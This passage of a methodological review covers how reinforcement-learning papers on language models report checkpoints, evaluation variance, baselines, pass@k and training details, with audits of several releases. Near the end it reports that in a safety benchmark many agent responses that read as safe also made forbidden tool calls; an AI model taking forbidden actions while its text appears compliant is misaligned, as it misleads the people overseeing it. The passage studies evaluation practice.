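The best of the ten would therefore score about 64% on average, although every checkpoint's true accuracy is 50%. The table shows the same calculation for two benchmarks, using the standard deviations that Ettinger and colleagues measured.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Inflation, best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
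| AIME, one attempt per problem | 9.1 | 7.7 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| GPQA | 1.48 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If some checkpoints really are better, part of the chosen checkpoint's lead is real and the inflation is smaller. Retesting the chosen checkpoint with fresh samples removes the inflation from sampling, but not the advantage of a checkpoint that happens to suit those particular problems. Researchers should therefore choose the checkpoint using a separate set of problems.

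A real peak in accuracy can also be short-lived. In one group of 96 random-reward runs by Mao and colleagues, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 were at or above 50% at the end. The method would look successful in 36% of runs if a paper reported the best checkpoint, but in only 16% if it reported the last one.

A stopping rule fixed before training prevents most of these problems. It could be as simple as "train for 1,000 steps and report the last checkpoint" or "evaluate every 100 steps on 500 validation problems and report the checkpoint with the highest score". The rule should also cover failed runs. Several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs diverged partway through, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8B runs but not the larger model's. A restarted run has a different history from an uninterrupted one, even if its final curve looks smooth.

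### What to publish

The Allen Institute published the training logs and intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, which lets others redraw the training curves and test a different stopping point. Verma's logs record individual rollouts, including the question, reward components, searches, answer and type of error, so readers can regrade old answers with a corrected reward.

A paper on a training run should publish:

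- the full logs behind every curve, without smoothing, and a sample of complete rollouts from the start, middle and end of training;
- the definition of a step, with the total number of steps, answers and generated tokens;
- the GPU type and GPU-hours for the final run, and separately for sweeps, evaluation and failed runs;
- every run tried, including discarded ones, with its settings and the reason for dropping it;
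- the range of each sweep and the score of each candidate, not just the winner's;
- the stopping rule, the date on which the team fixed it and any departure from it, including restarts;
- the data used to choose the checkpoint, the number of checkpoints compared, and the score of the last checkpoint beside that of the chosen one;
- for merged models, the checkpoints and weights used, and for informal tests, the questions and the criteria.

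## Reporting the evaluation

Two teams can test the same weights on the same benchmark and get scores 15 points apart, which is more than the gain many papers claim for a new training method. Scores depend on the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the software and chance. A paper has to give these details for both the starting model and the trained one, because the claimed gain is the difference between their scores.

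### How far a score moves when the model stays the same

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500, changing only the evaluation seed, which controls the sampling of answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because sampling can give one pass over 30 problems a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, and the paper's main table lists no standard deviation above 8.9 on AIME 2024.

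They then varied other parts of the evaluation.

| What changed | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster (five compared) | 8 points for a 1.5B model, 6 for a 7B model |
| Evaluation software (two compared) | 4.5 points for one model, none for another |

Lowering the token limit or leaving out the chat template for instruction-tuned models also reduced scores. Some of the hardware effect may be due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages will typically differ by about 4.4 points even on identical hardware. The software comparison used only three seeds.

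Published evaluations of these and similar models used temperatures between 0 and 0.7 and from 1 to 64 attempts per problem, so Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many of the models on one type of GPU with the same software. They tuned temperature and top-p for each model and used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for larger benchmarks. The table shows how much some of the models trained with reinforcement learning gained over their starting models.

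| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| Light-R1 | R1-Distill 7B | +0.7 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
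| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. They count DeepScaleR as the only robust success among the models trained from DeepSeek's distilled checkpoints. Training from base models worked better, but LIMR and Oat-Zero lost their AIME gains on the newer 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, though leaked problems in the base model's pretraining data could also explain it.

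The paper's verdict is somewhat harsher than its results justify. Its opening figure compares the average scores of trained models with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, although the paper calls it not significant. Its lead on AIME 2025 is less than one standard error, so doubt about the model is still reasonable.

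Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. But several of their SFT models learned from the reasoning traces of much stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. All the retested models are small and date from early 2025 or before. The findings about measurement still apply, but the unfavourable conclusion about reinforcement learning doesn't extend to longer runs on larger models, such as the one that produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

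### What an error bar covers

A benchmark score varies because the model samples its answers and because the benchmark contains only some of the problems it could have contained. For n problems with k attempts at each, the standard error (SE) of the average score follows from

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{k}\right)$$

Here p is the model's chance of solving a given problem. The first term comes from the choice of problems. The second comes from the sampling of answers, and is the only one that shrinks with more attempts.

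Suppose a model averages 50% on 30 problems, solving half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Error from sampling answers | Error from having 30 problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

With 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the sampling error is at most 1.6 points, whatever the mix of difficulties. If a paper reports "50 ± 1" on this basis, the ±1 describes how much the score would vary if the model attempted the same problems again, so it doesn't show that the model would score between 49% and 51% on next year's competition.

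Comparing two models on the same problems removes much of the remaining error, since a hard problem is usually hard for both. The standard error should be calculated from the gain on each problem. If these gains have a standard deviation of 15 points across 30 problems, the average gain has a standard error of 15/√30 = 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 10.4 points, which is too large to detect most real improvements. Papers should therefore publish results for each problem.

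Larger benchmarks help too. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

Measuring how much results vary between training runs requires training the model several times with different seeds. Repeated evaluation of one checkpoint doesn't measure this variation. If a paper reports results "averaged over ten seeds" without specifying whether they are training or evaluation seeds, all ten results may come from one trained model.

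Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show how misleading one run can be. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing data selections and training schedules. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 (standard deviation 4.4 points). They evaluated with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the spread.

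The weakest run left out the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of its shortfall may be due to formatting. The experiment led the authors to drop five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one accuracy effect, of 6.9 points, because they had measured it across 15 separately trained models.

To estimate how many runs a comparison needs, they used the standard formula for a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ:

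$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where n is the number of training seeds for each version and σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per version and detecting 3.2 points takes about 40.

These numbers are rough because three runs give only an imprecise estimate of σ. The 95% interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7, so the number of seeds needed to detect a 3.2-point difference could be from 11 to about 1,600. The runs also used SFT with small trainable adapters, so the estimate doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning.

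Some reinforcement learning runs vary much less. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three DAPO runs in average score on 14 benchmarks. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs for locating items on a computer screen finished within 0.9 points of one another on each test. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points for research agents.

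These spreads aren't directly comparable. Averaging 14 benchmarks cancels some of the noise. The *WinDOM* runs all started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so their spread leaves out variation from the SFT stage. The seed also set the choice and order of prompts and the sampling of rollouts in *WinDOM*, but the order of the data and the initial adapter weights in *DAGent*. A paper should state what its seed changes and which stages it repeated.

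Even three seeds can expose a weak claim. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. These are the variant's leads on AIME:

| Training seed | Lead with one attempt | Lead with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The variant had an advantage with 256 attempts in all three seeds. The main experiment happened to use the seed where the variant's leads were largest. That seed alone would have suggested that the variant also helps with a single attempt, but the other two don't support this.

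### Understated baselines

A method looks better if its developers test the starting model with a prompt or settings that suit it badly. Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers from 2025. In most of them, the starting model scored well below its results in Qwen's own releases or in *A Sober Look*. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in those other evaluations. They suspect that the low starting scores came from unsuitable answer formats, poor answer extraction, the wrong temperature and short token limits.

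Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), for example, report in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same model before this training. The original paper's appendix uses another training problem, which worked almost as well, to help explain the gain.

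| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| No training, with the example in the prompt | 59.0 |
| Training on the example, with a reward for any readable answer | 65.4 |
| Training on the example, with a reward for the correct answer | 72.8 |

Most of the gain therefore didn't require a reward for correctness, though that reward added 7.4 points. The example in the prompt changed the answers themselves. Faulty answer extraction didn't cause the low baseline, since a language-model judge that ignored formatting still gave the untrained model only 35.8%.

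With the 7-billion-parameter version, putting the example in the prompt raised the average over six benchmarks from 22.4 to 37.4, and training on it raised the average to 40.2. Four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation code gave only 21.7. Wang and colleagues had found their example with the help of an earlier reinforcement learning run, so the stronger prompt also depended on training. *Mirage or Method* (2025) later found that training on one example worked only for tasks that already suited the model.

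The second case is the paper on random rewards, in which Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *A Sober Look* reports 64.3%, and two other papers report 63.6% and 64.8%. With a starting score of 64.3%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from rewarding the answer format disappears.

A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the LessWrong version of the critique, pointed out that that calculation may be unfair to the trained models, since better evaluation settings might raise their scores too. The critics agreed that retesting every model would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained weights. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledges that prompts can produce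 different baselines and reports that its findings hold across several prompts. The post also links to the team's models, so others can retest them.

Some gains remain even with a fair baseline. *A Sober Look* tested the starting and trained models with the same software, and three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 to 15 points higher than that model on MATH-500.

Scores for starting models may still have been too low in 2026. Fetanat reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 61% to 65% of problems from MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K within 32 attempts, depending on the grader. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model on MATH-500 with a single attempt. Fetanat's prompt or generation settings probably lowered the starting model's score, so the gain of about 30 points that all five graders found may be too large. The graders' agreement doesn't rule this out,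 because they all graded the same stored answers.

Teams can test the starting and trained models with the same software, first with the training prompt and then with the best prompt they can find for each model. If the trained model does better only with the training prompt, it may have learned little beyond how to respond to that prompt.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, averaged over the benchmark. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is

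$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k with

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. With 3 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. Putting p = 0.3 into the first formula would give 83.2%, and that method underestimates pass@k on average.

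The two metrics can favour different models. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy problems, p | Hard problems, p | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.5% | 45% | 86.1% |

Training nearly doubled the model's pass@1 score, but the trained model failed to solve some problems in 256 attempts that the original model could solve. Someone who needs a single answer would prefer the trained model, while someone who can sample many answers and check them reliably would prefer the original.

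Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In Fetanat's summary of the two sides, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models can solve more problems than their trained versions when both get many attempts, while ProRL, which presents a method for prolonged training, reported gains even with many attempts, including on some problems the base model never solved.

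*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied the question in formal theorem proving, where a program checks every step, so a lucky guess can't pass. Ordinary GRPO clearly improved results for up to 16 attempts, but the trained model did worse than the starting model when the number of attempts was large. Training made common correct proofs more likely but almost never did so for the rarest ones. To improve pass@k at large k, training has to raise the probability of solutions that appear about once in k attempts.

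Reducing the reward for correct proofs to which the model already assigned high probability improved results with many attempts, but slightly worsened them with one or two. Making more updates on each batch also helped, though it slowed training. The loss at large k (many attempts) therefore came from particular training choices, and a different recipe could avoid it. In synthetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues, reinforcement learning also enabled models to solve problems that the starting model could not.

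*A Sober Look* found no consistent loss of variety after training, but it tested at most ten attempts per problem. Some of its figures also cast some doubt on that conclusion. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, and its gain of 6.1 points on AMC 2023 became a loss of 1.7.

The quality of the training signal also matters. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained on correct labels beat the base model at every k. A model trained only on wrong labels roughly matched the base model on MATH-500 with one attempt and fell behind with more attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports more consistent gains at pass@256 after a teacher helped with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability. Because the teacher supplied new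 information, those gains don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

Pass@k can also reward lucky guesses on benchmarks with short answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) therefore also used a language model to check the reasoning on 50 hard problems.

| Metric | Before reinforcement learning | After |
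|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 53.5% | 64.6% |
| Pass@256 | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Pass@192 on hard problems, sound reasoning required | 46% | 56% |

The first row shows a clear improvement and the second almost none. The third suggests some new ability, but the difference is only five problems, which could be chance (p = 0.06) even if the trained model also solved every hard problem that the original did.

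The evidence doesn't settle the dispute in general. Ordinary GRPO can improve reliability but lose rare solutions, while other rewards, longer training and suitable problems can increase what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. A paper that claims new abilities should plot pass@k for both the starting and trained models, from one attempt up to the largest number its compute budget allows. It should also use tests that leave room for improvement. In Fetanat's programming tests, the starting model scored above 95% at pass@32 under both judges, so no method could have gained five points.

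### What to state

For the evaluation, a paper should give:

- the benchmark version and number of problems, the full prompt, temperature, top-p, token limit and grading code, with the software version and GPU type;
- the number of attempts per problem, and whether each error bar covers the sampling of answers, the choice of problems or repeated training;
- the number of training seeds for each version of the method, what the seed controls, and the score of every run;
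- the starting model's score with the same software, using both the training prompt and the best prompt found, with equal tuning effort for both models;
- the average gain per problem and its standard error;
- for pass@k, the values of k, the number of answers drawn, the estimator, and whether anyone or anything checked the reasoning;
- every sampled answer with its grade, so that others can recompute the scores.

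## What published papers disclose and what reproduction attempts found missing

Papers on reinforcement learning usually describe their method and report an average score. They are much less likely to report the number of training runs, the number of failed rollouts, or the final run's settings. Two audits from 2026 counted such omissions. Several teams have tried to retrain published models or rebuild published results with what the developers released, and their records show which details they had to guess.

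### Two audits from 2026

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment methods, which try to determine which tokens, steps or tool calls made a rollout succeed. It also audits the full text of 42 papers, 15 on reasoning and 27 on agents, multi-agent systems or mixed settings.

| What the paper reports | Papers (of 42) |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that gives the whole rollout the same credit | 40 |
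| A test of the new component's own contribution | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 in full, 21 in part |
| The extra cost of the method, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Results from repeated training | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

One of the 15 reasoning papers repeated the training, compared with 9 of the other 27 papers. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). Another seven papers repeated only the evaluation.

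The 42 papers are a fixed subset of the survey's 56 core methods, not a random sample, so the shares can't be generalized to all reinforcement learning papers. Two researchers independently coded the same papers for another part of the survey and mostly agreed, but their agreement doesn't cover these counts. Zhang had not yet released the files that show where each item appears in the papers, so readers could not check individual entries.

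Masters and colleagues audited specific versions of 50 software repositories that compute benchmark scores or training metrics, including 15 libraries for reinforcement learning. For each, they traced what the code did when a rollout crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. None of the 50 reported the number of failed or skipped rollouts beside the headline score.

In 11 repositories, a failure could silently change the score. In 31, the code dropped failures without showing how many, and in 9 it logged them separately from the score. One repository is counted twice because its two evaluation paths behave differently. Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute, came closest to good practice. It raises an error by default, but a commonly used setting turns this off.

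The number of missing solutions can affect a comparison. SWE-agent and Agentless, two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o, attempted the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Their scores differ by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures, and by 13.3 points if only submitted solutions are scored. Either rule is defensible, but readers need both counts to convert one result into the other.

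Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover several kinds of software, so the sample isn't random either. Their finding concerns what the software reports. A careful team can still count failures itself and include them in its paper, though the software has no prompt to do so.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3

DeepSeek released R1's weights and its first report in January 2025. The report gave the GRPO objective, the types of reward and the prompt template for R1-Zero, but not the learning rate, KL coefficient, clipping limit or batch size. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, with a supplement of more than 70 pages, and the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* contains many of the same additions. The table compares both versions with the release of Olmo 3 Think.

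| Item | R1, January 2025 | R1, revised text and supplement | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Released | Released | Released, with intermediate checkpoints |
| Learning rate, KL coefficient and batch size for reinforcement learning | Missing | Stated | Stated, with the training code |
| Rewards | Types described | Formulas for combining the terms | Code released |
| Data for SFT | Approximate counts and a description | Statistics and sample traces | Released |
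| Data for learned reward models | Not described in detail | Numbers of pairs and labelled answers, source of the labels | Preference pairs released for DPO |
| Scores after each stage | R1-Zero and final R1 only | All intermediate checkpoints | All stages |
| Training cost | Missing | Stated | GPU time for several stages |
| Training logs | Missing | Selected curves | Released |

The later disclosures include choices that a reimplementer probably wouldn't have guessed. For R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set the clipping limit ε to 10, fifty times the common value of 0.2. This puts the limits on the probability ratio at −9 and 11. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and clipping doesn't restrict how much probability tokens in bad answers can lose. DeepSeek warns that a lower ε can cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while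 a higher one may make training unstable.

Even with this number, the clipping rule is unclear. The formula in the revised text uses the probability ratio of the whole answer, while the original GRPO used a separate ratio for each token. The two can give very different results at this setting. If an update makes every token in a 1,000-token answer 0.25% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.0025, far below the limit of 11, but the ratio for the whole answer is 1.0025¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 12, so the answer would drop out of the update. A reader needs the code to know which rule DeepSeek used. The paragraph on R1-Zero's settings gives no clipping limit.

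The description of the batches also needs some interpretation. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time, 16 to each question, and split them randomly into 16 batches of 512. It also states that each training step contained 32 different questions, which is possible only if the random split kept all the answers to a question together. Splitting the answers individually would put about 330 different questions in each batch.

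DeepSeek also disclosed that it raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, and that both accuracy and length then jumped. A reader who saw only the training curve might take the jump for a sudden change in the model's reasoning.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) also describes the base model's pretraining data. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also states that the base model had seen a large amount of reasoning text. R1-Zero's base model had therefore already been trained on examples of reasoning, even though R1-Zero had no SFT stage, and repeating the experiment with a different base model may give a different result for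 that reason alone.

Olmo 3's release goes further because outsiders can inspect the data and logs instead of relying on a summary. It is still incomplete in places, since no one can repeat the informal tests that helped the developers choose an SFT checkpoint.

Reflection's 2026 report on its open-weight model Beam gives enough detail to reuse its distillation loss, but repeating the run would also require Reflection's own data and thousands of GPUs. Closed laboratories publish far less about training. In its system card for o1, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, but did not give the algorithm, reward or settings.

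### Rebuilding R1 from the first report

Hugging Face started its Open R1 project within days of R1's release to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not published. This kind of work requires decisions that a paper may never mention. For example, Open R1 gives every program in a batch a reward of 0 when the sandbox fails, and DeepSeek's description of its reward does not show whether DeepSeek did the same.

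DAPO reports that its initial run of plain GRPO scored well below DeepSeek on AIME 2024, using the same base model. The gap could come from the clipping limit, the training problems or something else that DeepSeek's report left out. DAPO eventually passed DeepSeek's score, but it used its own techniques, so it remains unclear how DeepSeek reached that score.

### Retraining OLMo 2 from public material

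*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of missing information, though its aim was to measure the trace that a document leaves in a model trained on it. This required two versions of OLMo 2 1B whose training differed only in a set of inserted documents. The Allen Institute for AI had released its data, code and many checkpoints, so one version could be the Institute's own model after mid-training. Banaei and colleagues made the other by repeating the mid-training stage, which took 23,852 updates on 50 billion tokens. They then put both versions through SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR.

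OLMo 2 is one of the best-documented models available, but they still found gaps and contradictions.

| Stage | Problem | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | The configuration file gives an auxiliary loss a weight of 10⁻⁵, but the trainer ignores the file and applies 10⁻⁴ | Left the trainer unchanged, so the weight was 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | The Institute's logged run sums the loss over tokens, but the code averages it by default | Used the average |
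| SFT | The logged run's starting checkpoint is not public | Started from the end of mid-training |
| DPO | The chosen code version lacks a necessary configuration file | Copied the file from another version |
| RLVR | The original configurations and code version are not public; the names of the runs give learning rates of 7×10⁻⁷ and 9×10⁻⁷, but the published commands give 5×10⁻⁷ | Used 5×10⁻⁷ |
| RLVR | One required library version is no longer available for download | Used the next version |

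The difference in the SFT loss is easy to overlook because averaging and summing both work. The code processed two conversations at a time and combined 64 pairs into a batch. Suppose one pair contains 200 answer tokens and another contains 2,000. Averaging within each pair gives a token in the first pair ten times the weight of a token in the second, while summing gives every token the same weight. Summing also produces much larger gradients. The optimiser largely compensates for a constant change in scale, but the recipe caps gradient size, and a summed loss would probably reach that cap far more often.

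For DPO, the team could answer most such questions from the public log. The team's settings matched those of the original run except for file names and the starting model, and both runs took 2,905 steps. For RLVR, the team had no log and could only follow the published commands. The team also had to select each checkpoint explicitly rather than rely on the model's name, because the default download of OLMo 2 1B differs from the endpoints of all three of the Institute's seeded mid-training runs.

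Banaei and colleagues did not measure how much the loss rule changed the finished model. Their main comparison didn't require it, because they post-trained both versions in the same way. They found that 89% of the inserted documents' average effect remained after post-training. Comparing their retrained model with the Institute's released chat model would have mixed the effect of the documents with that of the different loss.

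The team could not fully avoid this problem in mid-training, where it used 16 GPUs instead of the Institute's 256. The two runs also used different low-level routines. The team could not rule out that these differences partly explain why some documents became more likely even though neither version had trained on them. It attributes the increase mainly to the inserted documents, because the increase was largest for arXiv papers, which made up 90% of the inserted text.

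### RECLAIM: AI agents as reproducers

People have rarely tried to reproduce large numbers of papers. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers on many machine learning topics. For each paper, the researchers set in advance one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on GPU time. Four agents each made one attempt per paper, using its text and whatever its authors had released. A separate language model judged from the logs and outputs whether each attempt had succeeded, and its judgments agreed fairly well with human graders' (an F1 score of 0.82).

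| Released by the authors | Share of 687 NeurIPS papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data, no weights | 44% | 27% (9 of 33) |
| No code, but public data | 13% | 15% (5 of 33) |

The other 10% of the 687 papers had no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not get. Across all four agents, 60 of 268 attempts succeeded when the authors had released code, compared with 13 of 132 when they had not. The two groups contain different papers, so those without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, the gap between papers with everything released and papers without code is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between papers with and without weights could be due to chance.

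The agents themselves caused many of the failures. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main problem was that the agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so 41% is not an upper limit on what AI could reproduce in 2026. By comparison, a long-running human effort that they cite reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, though the papers were older and the person had much more time.

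Another 76 attempts ran the right experiment faithfully but missed the published result by more than the tolerance. No human tried to reproduce these papers on the same machines, so it is unclear whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper caused the mismatch. RECLAIM's success rates therefore don't measure the share of papers whose results are true.

For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the paper. Only 20 of the 100 papers stated how much compute the chosen experiment needed clearly enough for the team to use the figure directly.

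### Is released code enough?

Researchers sometimes reply to complaints about missing details that everything is in the code, with some justification. In the rebuild of OpenAI's summarisation work, an initial value in the code was 45 times the one in the paper, a discrepancy that readers could not have found from the paper alone. In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful attempts ran the authors' own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failures that the team classified.

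Code alone doesn't show which of its options a run used. The OLMo 2 code could sum or average the SFT loss, and only the command and the log showed which option the Institute had chosen. The configuration file gave a value for the auxiliary loss, but the program never used it. A release therefore has to include the exact code version, the command and the log of the final run.

Code also stops working as libraries disappear and hardware changes. In RECLAIM, one agent failed to build the software for eight of the papers whose materials were all released. For five of them, a required package had no prebuilt version for the test machines' processors.

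Running the code also doesn't reveal which choices the developers consider part of the method. Someone applying the method to another model has to change some settings, and can't tell from a configuration file which ones the result depends on. If the code and the paper disagree, the code shows what happened, but not whether the developers intended it. Complete code, data and logs may be enough for a rerun, but a reimplementation or a replication also needs the written explanation.

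### Why developers leave details out

Some omissions are deliberate. A training recipe can cost millions of dollars to develop, and competitors could copy a published one immediately. Developers may also worry that a full recipe, particularly one with data for teaching a model hacking or biology, would help people who want to cause harm. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, data and training method out of its 2023 report, citing both competition and safety.

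Commercial and security concerns are good reasons to withhold some details. A company that spent months building a set of training problems has an interest in keeping it private, and a laboratory may be right not to publish prompts that teach a model to attack computer networks. These concerns are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of training seeds, the share of failed rollouts or the meaning of an error bar, which would help a competitor or an attacker very little. The averaging rule and the clipping limit have some commercial value, but a paper that claims its loss is better than GRPO can't support the claim without disclosing them.

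Page limits are a weaker explanation for missing details, because conferences restrict the main text but usually allow long appendices, and developers can release configuration files separately. DeepSeek's supplement shows how much a developer can add when a journal allows the space and reviewers ask questions.

Cost is a more serious obstacle, because reinforcement learning can now use more computing time than pretraining, as it did for Beam. No one can expect Reflection to repeat such a run five times. But a developer can still report that it ran the training only once, and it can measure the variation between seeds on a smaller model. High cost also makes the records more valuable, since few outsiders could generate them again. Cost does not seem to explain the whole pattern in Zhang's audit, however. Training agents usually costs more than training on reasoning problems, yet the papers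 on agents reported repeated training more often.

Developers also leave out details they don't know about. Anyone who copied the weight of 10⁻⁵ from the OLMo 2 configuration file into a paper would have published the wrong number, even though the file appears to disclose the setting fully. Only a record of the values the program actually used would catch this kind of mistake.

### Checklists and rollout cards

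Many conferences require authors to fill in a checklist. NeurIPS asks, among other things, whether a paper gives error bars and the computing resources for each experiment, and authors may answer "no" and explain why. The checklist makes authors consider these items and gives reviewers an obvious place to object. It doesn't ensure that the answer is useful. RECLAIM's papers all come from NeurIPS 2025, and 80 of the 100 still didn't state the cost of the chosen experiment in a directly usable form. (Some may have given a total for the whole paper, which would satisfy the question without helping someone who wants to repeat one experiment.)

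A general checklist can also miss the settings that matter most in a particular field. Zhang's proposed checklist for credit assignment requires the base model, the training data, a baseline, the exact definition of the metric and the total GPU-hours, and it recommends reporting the variation over at least three seeds. It has no entry for the learning rate, the clipping limit, the averaging rule or the sampling temperature, so two teams could truthfully give the same answers and still train with different losses.

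Masters and colleagues propose rollout cards, which preserve evidence instead of relying on authors' answers about it. A card contains the complete record of a set of rollouts, including the task, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, the timing and any failures. It also gives the rule used to turn the record into a score and lists everything the rule left out. If authors can't publish part of the record for privacy or licensing reasons, the card has to state what is missing and why.

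Masters and colleagues tested the idea on records that other researchers had published. In a benchmark of agents' responses to harmful requests, 1,002 of the 4,855 responses whose text counted as safe also included a forbidden tool call, which a score based only on the text would have missed. They also applied different scoring rules to the same submissions to MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% if a submission had to beat the median entry and 13.3% if it had to win a gold medal.

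The examples show what complete records make possible, but Masters and colleagues picked cases where enough of the record survived. Most of the public releases they looked at contained only final outputs. No one has yet shown that results published with rollout cards are reproduced more often.

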